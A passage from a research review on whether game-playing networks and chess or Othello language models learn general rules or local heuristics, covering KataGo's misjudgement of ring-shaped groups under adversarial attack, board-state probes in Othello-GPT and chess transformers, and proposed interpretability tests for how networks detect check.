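Nobody has published an equally detailed account of how a network counts liberties. In a comment on Du's article, Wu cited earlier reports of Leela Zero failing to detect that a large group was in atari. He took this as a sign that such networks learn "a bunch of heuristics on top of heuristics" instead of a correct general procedure.

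He also doubted that a network would represent the literal number of liberties. Strong players care about how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent must first make a preparatory connection. A probe for literal liberties could therefore do badly on a network that represents the number of moves needed for capture well.

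*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) trained linear probes on two Go policy networks to predict which terms, such as "atari" and "ko", would appear in human comments on a position. Features based on local patterns could be decoded from early layers, while the terms from comments were easiest to predict from later ones. But commentators mention an atari only when it matters, so the later layers may reflect which situations are important as much as which are present.

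There are also few studies of KataGo's internal workings. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) looked for sets of stones that affect KataGo's value estimate only in combination, a larger version of the interaction that Litman measured for chess forks. Most of the interactions it found involved many stones. This is evidence against an evaluation that simply adds up small templates, but the interactions were measured by removing stones, which can create boards unlike any in real games. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used KataGo's estimate of which player will own each point to measure human games, but did not investigate how the network makes that estimate.

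### A ring that superhuman programs misjudge

The most informative evidence about how programs recognise groups is a type of position that KataGo misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before the capture.

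This adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo in all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. With 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one position examined), far more than it needs to beat the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even with ten million visits, it lost 72% of 50 games.

More search helped, but less than one might expect. KataGo's search concentrates on moves that its network rates highly, and it scores the resulting positions with the same network. If the network is wrong about the ring, then until the capture is close, the search will probably spend little time on moves that would save the ring.

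Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another self-taught program. These low rates are still higher than a player this weak should achieve, which is almost zero. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

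### Counting round a loop

Wu's proposed explanation, in a discussion of the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, is that a network could count liberties by passing totals from stone to stone, since a convolution passes information only between neighbouring points. If a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west. The Sokoban networks extend their plans from square to square in a similar way.

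In a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, information about each liberty reaches each stone by only one route, so the totals can be correct. In a ring, a total can return to the stone where it started and be counted again. If the ring has three liberties, the total at that stone would rise to six, then to nine after another circuit. The KataGo network in the experiment had 40 blocks with two convolutions each, enough for information to go round a loop of 24 stones more than three times.

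A conventional program avoids double counting by skipping points it has already counted. A network would need extra activations to track where each count came from, and it would gain little from them, since by Wu's estimate large rings that are not already safe arise in fewer than one game in 1,000. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, but a few layers are enough to span them, so the network can handle them separately.

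One participant objected that this explanation must be incomplete, because KataGo solves other problems involving surrounded stones and liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those successes support his account. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. He was more than 70% confident in his explanation, but stressed that he had not directly confirmed it.

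He later suggested that the network may miscount eyes as well as liberties, which fits KataGo's behaviour better. KataGo's inputs explicitly mark groups with three, two or one liberties, so a network that only overestimated liberties should detect the danger as the last few disappeared. But a group with two real eyes is safe even if it has no other liberties. If the network counted one partial eye several times around the ring, it could still evaluate the group as alive even when the input marked it as low on liberties.

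Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring on one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The channels are plausible places to look for an inflated count, but the researchers did not alter them to test whether they cause the error.

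### Retraining and a different architecture

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wu, writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, reported that most of the improvement was in positions not far from the final capture. He expected the improvement to take several more generations of networks to spread back to earlier positions.

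Wang's team then trained the adversary further against a repaired network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and tried two other defences. In each case below, the researchers had trained the adversary specifically against that network or a closely related one:

| Network | Visits per move | Games lost to ring attacks |
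|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates show that retraining made the networks harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. They do not form a trend, because the amount of search and the effort put into each attack varied.

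In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games when it had enough search. The next adversary then used a slightly different ring, changing its size, its location or the arrangement of stones inside it. A separately trained adversary beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version. The defence did offer some protection with more search, as the same adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

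Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's idea that convolutions were to blame by training a vision transformer, whose attention layers can connect distant points directly instead of passing information from neighbour to neighbour. They trained it from scratch by self-play to roughly the level of top human players, but it also misjudged rings, even on 11 × 11 boards. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

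The failure therefore does not require convolutions. This weakens one part of Wu's explanation but not another, since a transformer could also learn to add up liberties or eyes without tracking which ones it had counted. That method is simpler and almost always works. Tseng and colleagues suggested that self-play causes the failure, because a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

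The result also bears on KataGo's new transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is not a test on rings, and Tseng's experiment gives little reason to expect a change of architecture alone to fix misreadings of rings.

### Did the network have a general rule?

Before anyone found the failure, KataGo's results looked like good evidence that its network had a general rule for judging groups. The program had beaten the best human players in positions no one had seen before, with groups of countless shapes. It could not have done this by storing a template for each shape.

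But a general rule can still be wrong. If Wu is right, the network applies one procedure to groups of every shape, and the procedure gives the right answer whenever the group has no large loop. This procedure is more general than a template, but it differs from the rule in a conventional program. Ordinary games would hardly reveal the difference because the two rarely disagree.

Retraining on extra examples does not seem to have taught the networks the correct rule either. A network that counted each liberty and eye once would handle a new ring as well as an old one, but Tseng's retrained networks handled familiar rings and failed on variations that people find no harder. At least for rings, they seemed to have learned a growing number of special cases rather than a single rule.

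## Do models trained only on lists of moves keep a model of the board?

Unlike the neural networks described so far, which received the board as part of their input, a language model trained on game records receives only the moves. When it reads "e4 e5 Nf3" and predicts a legal reply, its input doesn't include the positions of the pieces. If its activations contain a record of those positions, called a board-state model, it must have built that record from the moves.

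In the running example, the list of moves might end with "a8e8", a black rook going from a8 to e8. To determine whether White is in check, the model must have tracked the white king to e1 and worked out what stands on the six squares between them. If White played "e2e4" near the start of the game, the pawn still blocks the file unless a later move took it off. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) found that when a chess model could see only roughly the last 25 moves, fewer of its predicted moves were legal, especially if it had been trained on few games.

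The notation also affects what a model has to work out. "a8e8" is in UCI notation, which gives only the starting and landing squares. Ordinary chess notation would record the same move as "Re8+" if it gave check, with the letter identifying the piece and the plus sign marking the check. A model that reads this notation doesn't have to detect the check itself, but it still has to find a legal reply.

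### A board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers first found this kind of board model in a network that plays Othello. In this game, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of enemy discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A game record lists only the squares played, so working out a disc's present colour requires tracking every later move that turned it over.

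In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves from lists of Othello moves. Non-linear probes could decode the contents of each square accurately from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and ran the rest of the network. The predicted moves tended to be legal on the edited board, although the input had not changed.

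In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why the earlier linear probes had failed. Those probes were trained to detect black and white discs, but the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Suppose an activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". On Black's turn, +1 means a black disc, and on White's turn it means a white one. A linear probe for black discs would have to reverse the sign every turn, which it cannot do because it only adds up weighted activations. A linear probe for "mine" can read the number directly.

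With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards. Researchers could also edit a square more simply, by adding a direction to the activations. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, repeated such edits and reported that the network predicted almost only moves that were legal on the edited board.

These results came from a network trained on randomly generated games. The same methods had worked poorly on a network trained on human games, so it remained unclear whether a network would develop a model of the board from human games.

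### The chess version

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human Othello games. He trained two transformers on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times the number of Othello games. They read ordinary chess notation one character at a time and learned to predict the next character. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a random sample of 100 games, every game had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model was not repeating games from its training data.

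For each square, Karvonen trained a linear probe to choose between 13 possibilities: the 12 kinds of piece and an empty square. The best probes were 99.6% accurate on new games, compared with about 75% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Most squares are empty late in a game, which inflates overall accuracy, but the probes also did well on each kind of piece separately.

He then edited the network's record of the board. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. He left the list of moves unchanged and sampled five moves from the edited network. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41% to 92%. Without the edit, most illegal moves were moves of the missing piece.

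The edit could have produced much of this improvement just by discouraging the network from moving the pawn. However, only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% must have been legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen landing on c2. This is better evidence that other pieces' moves depend on the same record. In the running example, deleting the e4 pawn would put White in check, so the king should no longer be able to move to e2. Karvonen's totals do not show whether the networks made such adjustments.

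The networks also encoded information about the players' skill. A probe could distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a random network. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the larger network won only 16.7% of the points against a weak setting of Stockfish. Adding a direction associated with strong players to its activations raised this to 43.2%. The network had apparently been predicting weak moves because the random openings resembled weak players' games.

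It is less clear how chess models extract a board from the list of moves. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar averaged the attention patterns of Toshniwal's model over 1,000 games. Of its 144 attention heads, 37 showed one of four regular patterns. Some heads attended to earlier starting squares when the model was predicting a starting square, and to earlier landing squares when it was predicting a landing square. Others attended mostly to one player's past moves.

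A network could use such heads to find each piece's latest square. It could also use them to continue familiar openings without a model of the board, and the study's games stopped after ten moves, when such openings are still common. Averaging over games also hides attention that depends on the position, such as that of a head that follows an open file. Davis and Sukthankar chose not to address whether the model tracks the board.

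### A board assembled from local rules

In 2024 a group that included Karvonen examined how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board. They concluded that it probably uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, instead of one general procedure for flipping discs.

Consider a rule of this kind for the fourth row. If a player has just placed a disc on a4, and both b4 and c4 are occupied, mark b4 as that player's. The rule does not check the colours, yet it is usually right:

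| Disc on b4 before the move | Disc on c4 | Is the rule right? |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own | Either colour | Yes, b4 keeps its colour |
| The opponent's | The player's own | Yes, the player traps b4 and turns it over |
| The opponent's | The opponent's | Only if the line of enemy discs ends at one of the player's own |

If all four combinations of colours were equally likely, the rule would be wrong at most a quarter of the time, for example when d4 was empty. A second rule could count against the first in those cases, and the network could add up the results. The researchers found that the evidence for a square's contents often rises and falls as the calculation passes through the network, as one would expect if many rules were adding evidence for and against the same conclusion.

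A conventional program would instead check the squares outwards from the new disc in each direction until it reached a disc of the same colour, an empty square or the edge. That procedure works on every row. The local rule covers only discs played on a4, so, as with templates, the model would need many more like it to cover the rest of the board. The researchers could not rule out that Othello-GPT also has a compact general procedure.

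Local rules may suit this kind of network, because a transformer that reads moves as separate symbols has no built-in information that a4 is next to b4 and must finish its calculation in a fixed number of layers.

The board-state model is still needed alongside the local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual units that follow readable rules, but keeps the earlier account in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. On this view, the local rules explain how the network fills in the board, and the remaining question is how often they do so wrongly.

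Yuan and Søgaard (2025) gave a more direct defence in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that all of them developed similar features for the board, with up to 99% accuracy in matching the features without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence for an Othello board-state model than earlier studies provided. It shows that the result is not peculiar to one architecture, but all seven models could still be using the same unreliable rules to compute the features.

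### Testing whether the board is coherent

A model can also have a high rate of legal moves without tracking the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 spaces, in which play continues until every column is full. A model that always gives each column the same probability has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

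They therefore proposed two tests that compare the model's predictions after different lists of moves. The first, called compression, uses lists that lead to the same position. In chess, it would work like this:

1. Give the model "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3" and, separately, "g1f3 e7e5 e2e4". Both lists lead to the same position with Black to move.
2. Collect continuations that the model accepts after the first list. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every step in it a probability above a threshold, such as 1%.
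3. Test whether the model accepts the same continuations after the second list. Any that it accepts after only one of them count as errors, since the same moves are legal in both cases.

The second test, called distinction, uses lists that lead to different positions. If one list led to the open-file board and another to the board with the pawn on e4, moving the king to e2 would be legal only after the second list. A model that distinguished the boards should accept the move after that list and reject it after the first. Some different positions allow the same moves for several turns, so the test also examines longer continuations.

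Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to Li's Othello networks. The network trained on synthetic games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually treated two sequences of moves differently even when they led to the same board. When the researchers made the networks continue from moves the networks had not chosen, the one trained on synthetic games still produced almost perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Existing tests, based on legal moves and on probes, had given the two networks similar scores.

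The compression test can slightly understate how well a model that predicts human moves tracks the board. Karvonen's networks estimated the players' strength, and an unusual order of moves can be a clue to it. Such a model could track the position perfectly and still predict different replies after two lists of moves that lead to it, because different people tend to reach the position in different ways. A legal but foolish move might then fall just below the 1% threshold after one list and just above it after the other. Differences between players are a less plausible explanation when a model fails immediately after an unexpected move.

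### Forcing illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoided the threshold by counting only a model's first choice of move. A preference for good moves cannot explain an illegal first choice. They trained 24 chess transformers of about 86 million parameters on six sets of human, engine or random games in UCI notation. They then wrote an opponent that played only legal moves, choosing each to make an illegal reply from the model as likely as possible.

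This opponent caused an error in at least 97% of games against every model that had learned from random games. Errors included wrongly predicting that the game had ended, which made up about half of them in one case. The models trained to give equal probability to all legal moves often failed only after the game passed 150 moves, the longest length in training, so those failures are weak evidence of how they handle ordinary positions.

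A model trained on 16 million human games to predict the next symbol was more robust. On ordinary games, 99.85% of its moves were legal, and the opponent caused an error in just under 40% of games. That share rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

Balogh and Jelasity also questioned whether these models use the board that probes can read. Training a model and a linear probe together brought the probe's accuracy close to 100% but barely reduced the model's errors. When they instead chose moves to confuse the probe, the model trained on human games made relatively few mistakes. Of the illegal moves it did make, only 19% would have been legal on the board the probe read. For the other 81%, the activations contained enough information to rule the move out.

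These results seem to contradict Karvonen's, possibly because the two studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, after which the model has almost nothing left to compute, while Karvonen made his edits mainly in the middle and later layers. When he edited a single layer of his smaller network, 85.5% of its moves were legal on the altered board if he chose the best layer, but only 42.5% if he chose the last, barely more than the 41% without any edit. A network could use its board in the middle layers and still have an unused copy in the last. The 2026 results therefore show that an accurate board at the last layer does not prevent illegal moves, but they do not show that the models never use a board.

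### Which illegal moves do models make in check?

A model could make an illegal move because it has lost track of a piece, or because it has the right board but misapplies the rule about check. Toshniwal's study comes closest to separating these causes. Its main model learned from 200,000 games in UCI notation, which does not mark checks. The researchers gave it the moves of a game up to some point, then the starting square of a piece that could legally move, and recorded the landing square it predicted.

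Apart from a few moves that no piece could make, the illegal predictions were of three kinds. A "syntax" error is the wrong type of move for the piece on the starting square, such as a diagonal move by a rook. A "path obstruction" error is a move blocked by another piece. A "pseudo legal" error is an otherwise legal move that leaves the player's own king in check. On the open-file board, moving the king from e1 to e2 would be a pseudo legal error.

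Extra training data helped much more with some errors than with others. These are the numbers of errors in 1,000 positions where the model had to move a piece other than the one that moved in the real game:

| Training games | Syntax | Path obstruction | Pseudo legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 173 | 90 | 80 |
| 50,000 | 15 | 54 | 72 |
| 200,000 | 4 | 26 | 49 |

The slow decline in the last column is partly due to how errors are counted, because a move can be pseudo legal only if it has neither of the other faults. Among the moves without those faults, the error rate fell from about 11% to 5%, a much smaller improvement than for syntax errors, which almost disappeared. Identifying the piece on one square requires following only that piece, while detecting check requires the positions of the king, the attacker and everything between them.

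For the model trained on 200,000 games, Toshniwal and colleagues also divided the pseudo legal errors by whether the king was in check before the move. The first column of results covers the piece that moved in the real game, and the second covers a different piece that could have moved:

| Situation | Errors with the piece actually moved | Errors with another piece |
|---|---|---|
| In check, king moves | 1 of 27 | 2 of 20 |
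| In check, another piece moves | 7 of 26 | 16 of 33 |
| Not in check, king moves | 4 of 101 | 31 of 296 |
| Not in check, another piece moves | 0 of 835 | 0 of 619 |

The model's main weakness was answering a check with a piece other than the king. It failed in 23 of 59 such cases (39%), compared with 3 of 47 when the king moved. In one example, a black queen on c8 could legally move only to c7, to block the check. The model identified the queen and a clear path for it, but moved it to c6, which left the king in check.

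These are also the hardest positions in the test. A queen might be able to move to ten squares, only one of which ends the check, while a king in check often has several safe squares. A model that ignored checks would probably have failed much more often than 39% of the time. This one seems to respond to check without reliably identifying the squares that would block it. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that models may copy how players avoid check in the training games instead of learning a general procedure.

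The zeros in the bottom row do not establish that the model understands pins. Moving a pinned piece off its line would be an error of this kind, but the test used only pieces with at least one legal move. This excluded all pinned knights, as well as any pinned rook, bishop or queen that could not move along the line of the pin. The test also left out pawns, including pinned pawns like the one on e4. The paper illustrates one error in which a black bishop exposes its king, but it gives no error rate for pinned pieces.

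Other evidence from the same study suggests that tracking the pieces is not the main problem. The researchers trained a second model with occasional piece letters in its data, so they could ask it where a knight or rook stood. After training on 200,000 games, it gave a correct square at least 99.6% of the time. This test covered only the player's own pieces, so the model could still have misplaced the attacker in some of the failures. Path obstruction errors also show that it sometimes had trouble with the squares between a piece and its destination.

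Balogh and Jelasity's newer models made similar mistakes. Their most common errors always included trying to move a piece that had no legal move, either because it was blocked or because it could not answer a check. Moving a king next to the enemy king fell into another common group of errors. These categories also include other mistakes, such as illegal castling, so the error rate for check alone can't be calculated from them. Most of the complex errors were king moves in models trained on random games, and pawn moves in next-symbol models trained on large sets of human or engine games.

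They also tested whether the models recognised the end of a game. In games that finished in checkmate or stalemate, a model had to predict the end after the final move and nowhere earlier. The best model trained on random games succeeded 76% of the time, and the best trained on eight million engine games only 29%, although every game in the engine training data had ended according to the rules. The test is strict, because a single premature prediction counts as a failure, but a program that applied the exact rules for checkmate and stalemate would always pass.

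### Chatbots and the argument from illegal moves

General chatbots still make illegal chess moves, even though their training data includes the rules and many games. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats such errors as a symptom of generative AI's failure to form robust models of the world. He opens with an AI-generated video of a chess game in which Black reaches across the board and slides one of White's pawns sideways. Chess is a good test because its rules are few and exact, so a system that cannot follow them seems unlikely to have a reliable model of anything more complicated.

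The video is weak evidence about chatbots, since a video generator learns to produce plausible images, not legal games. ChessBench, a public ranking of language models, provides better evidence. In late July 2026, even the best model on it was losing up to 8.5% of its games through illegal moves, and weaker commercial models were losing up to about a third that way. These figures do not cover models released since.

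Counting games lost to illegal moves makes those moves look more frequent than they are. If a model makes 40 moves in a game and one illegal move loses it, a loss rate of 8.5% corresponds to about one illegal move in 450, and a loss rate of one third to about one in 100. At the 8.5% loss rate, about 99.8% of the model's moves would be legal, the same rate as for Karvonen's much smaller network, which was trained only on chess.

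Illegal moves also explain only part of the chatbots' weakness. The highest ChessBench rating in July was 1149, about the level of a casual player. A model playing equal opponents would gain only about 60 rating points if it won all of that 8.5% of games instead of losing them.

Marcus's argument shows that these chatbots cannot be choosing moves by applying exact rules to an accurate board, as Stockfish does, because a program that did so would never make an illegal move. But a model can make illegal moves and still keep a record of the board. Karvonen's network makes illegal moves too, and editing its record of the board changes how it plays.

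Some tests give the model the current position as well as the moves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a chess contest for chatbots that Kaggle ran with Google DeepMind. Each prompt contained the moves so far and a text code giving the position of every piece, but no list of legal moves. A chatbot that leaves its king in check under those conditions may have misread the code or misapplied the rule, but it did not have to reconstruct the board from the moves.

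Other tests measure only how well a model reconstructs the board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark by Cooper in which language models must work out the exact final position from a list of moves, without choosing a move. *Chess-World-Model* also provides ten million games for comparing how well different architectures track the board. If a model did well on such a test but still made illegal moves when in check, it would probably be failing to apply the rule rather than losing track of the pieces.

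## Which experiments could tell a template from a rule or a look-ahead?

A model that makes illegal moves when in check could be using stored templates, a loose sum of learned features or a faulty simulation of moves instead of the rule. All three could fail on the same position, but they should fail in different patterns, so researchers can distinguish some of them by changing a check in controlled ways.

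### What each account predicts

The table starts from the open-file board, with a white king on e1, a black rook on e8 and White to move. It compares a network that applies an exact rule with three others. One stores a template for each arrangement that was common in training, and another adds up local features such as "rook on the king's file" and "pawn in front of the king". The last plays out Black's legal moves to test whether any captures the king.

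| Change to the board | Exact rule (correct) | Templates | Local features | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare squares: king a6, rook h6 | Check | Missed if no template covers these squares | Weaker signal, some misses | Check |
| Longer line: rook moves from e3 to e8 | Check | Missed if templates cover only short lines | More misses with distance | Check |
| Unusual blocker: white queen on e7 | No check | No check | May report check | No check |
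| Doubled rooks on e7 and e8, pawn on e4 | No check | No check | May report check, if two rooks outweigh a pawn | No check |
| Twelve black rooks, the others off the king's lines | Check | Check | Unreliable | Check, unless there are too many pieces to follow |
| The rook is pinned to its own king | Check | Check | Check | No check |

The simulation goes wrong in the last row only because it is limited to legal moves.

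Templates differ from the rule only in the first two rows, and a network with all 896 templates for rook checks would not differ from it at all. The choice of test boards also matters. The attention head in Maia-3 looked like a fork detector until Litman tested it on forks by pawns.

### Positions outside the training data

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a network on kinds of boards it had never seen. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on about 528 million positions to imitate Stockfish's choice of move. Before training, they removed some 2.5 million positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on same-coloured squares. The network read the current position as text, and nothing stopped it from choosing an illegal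 move.

Mészáros and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the rules in a form that extends to new situations. The last column below shows how far each test bears on check:

| Test positions | Legal moves | Could a move leave the player's own king in check? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | Yes |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | Yes |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | Yes |
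| Other positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | Yes |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | No |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | No |
| 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | Only by moving next to the black king |

The most extreme boards are almost irrelevant to check because Black has only a king, so White can never be in check or have a pinned piece. Nearly all the illegal moves on these boards must break some other rule. In the starting positions, no black piece can attack the white king, whatever White plays.

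The puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces are more informative. The network made four illegal moves in 1,000 puzzles, each with a pinned piece. In one, a black queen on d5 would have given checkmate on g2, but a white queen on b3 was pinning it to the king. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 of the puzzles, so the network went wrong in about 1% of those.

That is not the same as recognising 99% of pins, because a network that ignored pins would also pass whenever another piece had the best move. A better test would use only positions where the pinned piece would have the best move if it were free, as with the queen on d5.

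These results are strong evidence against memory of whole positions. They are much weaker evidence against templates for a king, an attacker and the squares between them, because a third queen elsewhere on the board does not affect such a template.

### Equivalent positions with different evaluations

Another way to test for square-by-square knowledge is to give a program two positions that must have the same value and compare its evaluations. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did this with Leela, which scored each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win) after a search of 400 nodes. They rotated or reflected boards that had no pawns or castling rights, swapped the two players' set-ups, and compared evaluations before and after a move that was forced or that Leela recommended.

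| Test | Positions | Evaluation changed by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged set-ups | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Large changes were rare, but in one example a rotation or exchange changed the player's estimated chance of winning by 69%. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures with a genetic algorithm, which found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did.

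Leela's good result on positions with the two sides exchanged may have little to do with learning. If its network receives the board from the point of view of the side to move, as AlphaZero's does, the original and exchanged positions give it almost the same input. Rotating the board does change the input, and ordinary play doesn't require a network to treat files and ranks alike.

Features tied to particular squares could cause such failures, but an inconsistent evaluation is not evidence that a program detects check incorrectly. Stockfish, which has an exact rule for check, also failed some cases of every test. A position's value depends on much more than check, and a limited search can give different results for equivalent starting positions.

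Researchers could use the same transformations to test a probe for check or the legality of a network's moves. Rotating the open-file board clockwise puts the white king on a4, the black rook on h4 and the black king on g1. White is still in check and still has four legal moves. The version with a blocker needs a knight instead of the e4 pawn, because pawns move in only one direction. Rotation moves the knight to d4, where it still blocks the line.

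Reflecting a position left to right preserves how pawns move but not how castling works. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which describes a reflection test for language models, had to remove castling rights from 349 of 500 reflected positions, so those positions are only approximately equivalent to the originals. A test for check avoids this problem because castling rights don't affect whether a king is under attack.

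### Swapping one step of the calculation

While these tests compare only answers, an interchange intervention tests the steps that lead to an answer. Researchers write down a candidate algorithm and match each of its variables to some of the network's activations. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace the chosen activations with their values from another input, the source. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

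If the network's and the algorithm's outputs agree after every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description whose variables have the same effects as the matching parts of the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) points out that one formalism can represent both symbolic programs and neural networks, which makes the comparison possible. The studies of Leela's look-ahead also use activation patching to copy activations between boards, but they have no algorithm that predicts the output after every swap.

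In practice the network and the algorithm rarely agree perfectly. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses a graded score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the two give the same output. Correct answers on ordinary inputs do not guarantee a high score. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that always behaves correctly but fails some of the swaps.

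For check, the test needs a move whose legality depends on check alone. Moving the king to e2 is unsuitable, because a network might rule it out by detecting that the rook attacks e2. With an extra white pawn on a2, the move a3 is legal exactly when White is not in check. A candidate algorithm could then be:

1. *Aligned*: is there an enemy rook or queen on the king's file?
2. *Clear*: is every square between the king and that piece empty (or every square to the edge, if there is no such piece)?
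3. *Check*: are both answers yes?
4. Allow a3 only if *check* is no.

| Board | Aligned | Clear | Check | Is a3 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook on e8, open file | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rook on e8, white pawn on e4 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rook on b8, open e-file | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose the base is the board with the pawn and the source is the open-file board. Copying the activations for *clear* from the source into the base should make the network reject a3, even though the pawn is still on e4. But this result is consistent with almost any account, because the source contains a check and the copied activations might encode the check itself rather than only the open file.

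The board with the rook on b8 is a much better source. White is not in check on that board or on the base board. But if the network combines *aligned* from the base board with *clear* from the source, it should act as though White were in check and reject a3. A set of templates for complete arrangements cannot produce this result, because neither board matches a template, so there is no active detector to copy. As a control, a probe should still find the pawn on e4 after the swap. Otherwise the swap may have just erased the pawn from the network's representation of the board.

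The following swaps all use the board with the pawn on e4 as the base:

| Account | What to copy, and from where | Predicted effect | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | The detector for "king e1, rook e8", from the open-file board | The network rejects a3 | Copying *clear* from the board with the rook on b8 creates a check |
| Exact rule | *Clear*, from the board with the rook on b8, then from other files and lengths | The network rejects a3 every time | The swap works only for some files or lengths |
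| Local features | "No pawn in front of the king", from the board with the rook on b8 | Support for a3 falls by an amount that varies with the squares | One swap works equally well for every blocker, file and length |
| Simulation | "A rook arrives on e1", from a board with the king on d1 and an open e-file | The network rejects a3 | No record of the rook's arrival affects a3 |

A network may give a3 a low score for other reasons, so researchers would need to measure the change in that score over many boards. They could also test whether *clear* feeds into *check*. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines recursive swaps, in which the copied values come from a run that already contains a swap. If *clear* does feed into *check*, copying the activations for *check* from the edited run into a run on a third board should make the network reject a3 there too.

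None of the chess studies described so far reports these swaps for check. Even if the simulation swap worked, it would not distinguish simulation from a rule that marks the squares a rook attacks, because both give the same squares for a single move.

A longer tactic can separate look-ahead from a template or a rule. In the earlier knight sacrifice on g6, Black's h-pawn takes the knight and opens the h-file for mate. On a second board, Black also has a pawn on f7, which can take the knight instead and leave h7 occupied. Both boards start with a pawn on h7, so only a network that updates the board as it looks ahead would record a difference on that square after the capture. Copying the record that h7 is still occupied from the second board to the first should weaken the network's preference for the sacrifice. If researchers could find no such record, or if changing it had no effect, the case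 for look-ahead in this tactic would be much weaker.

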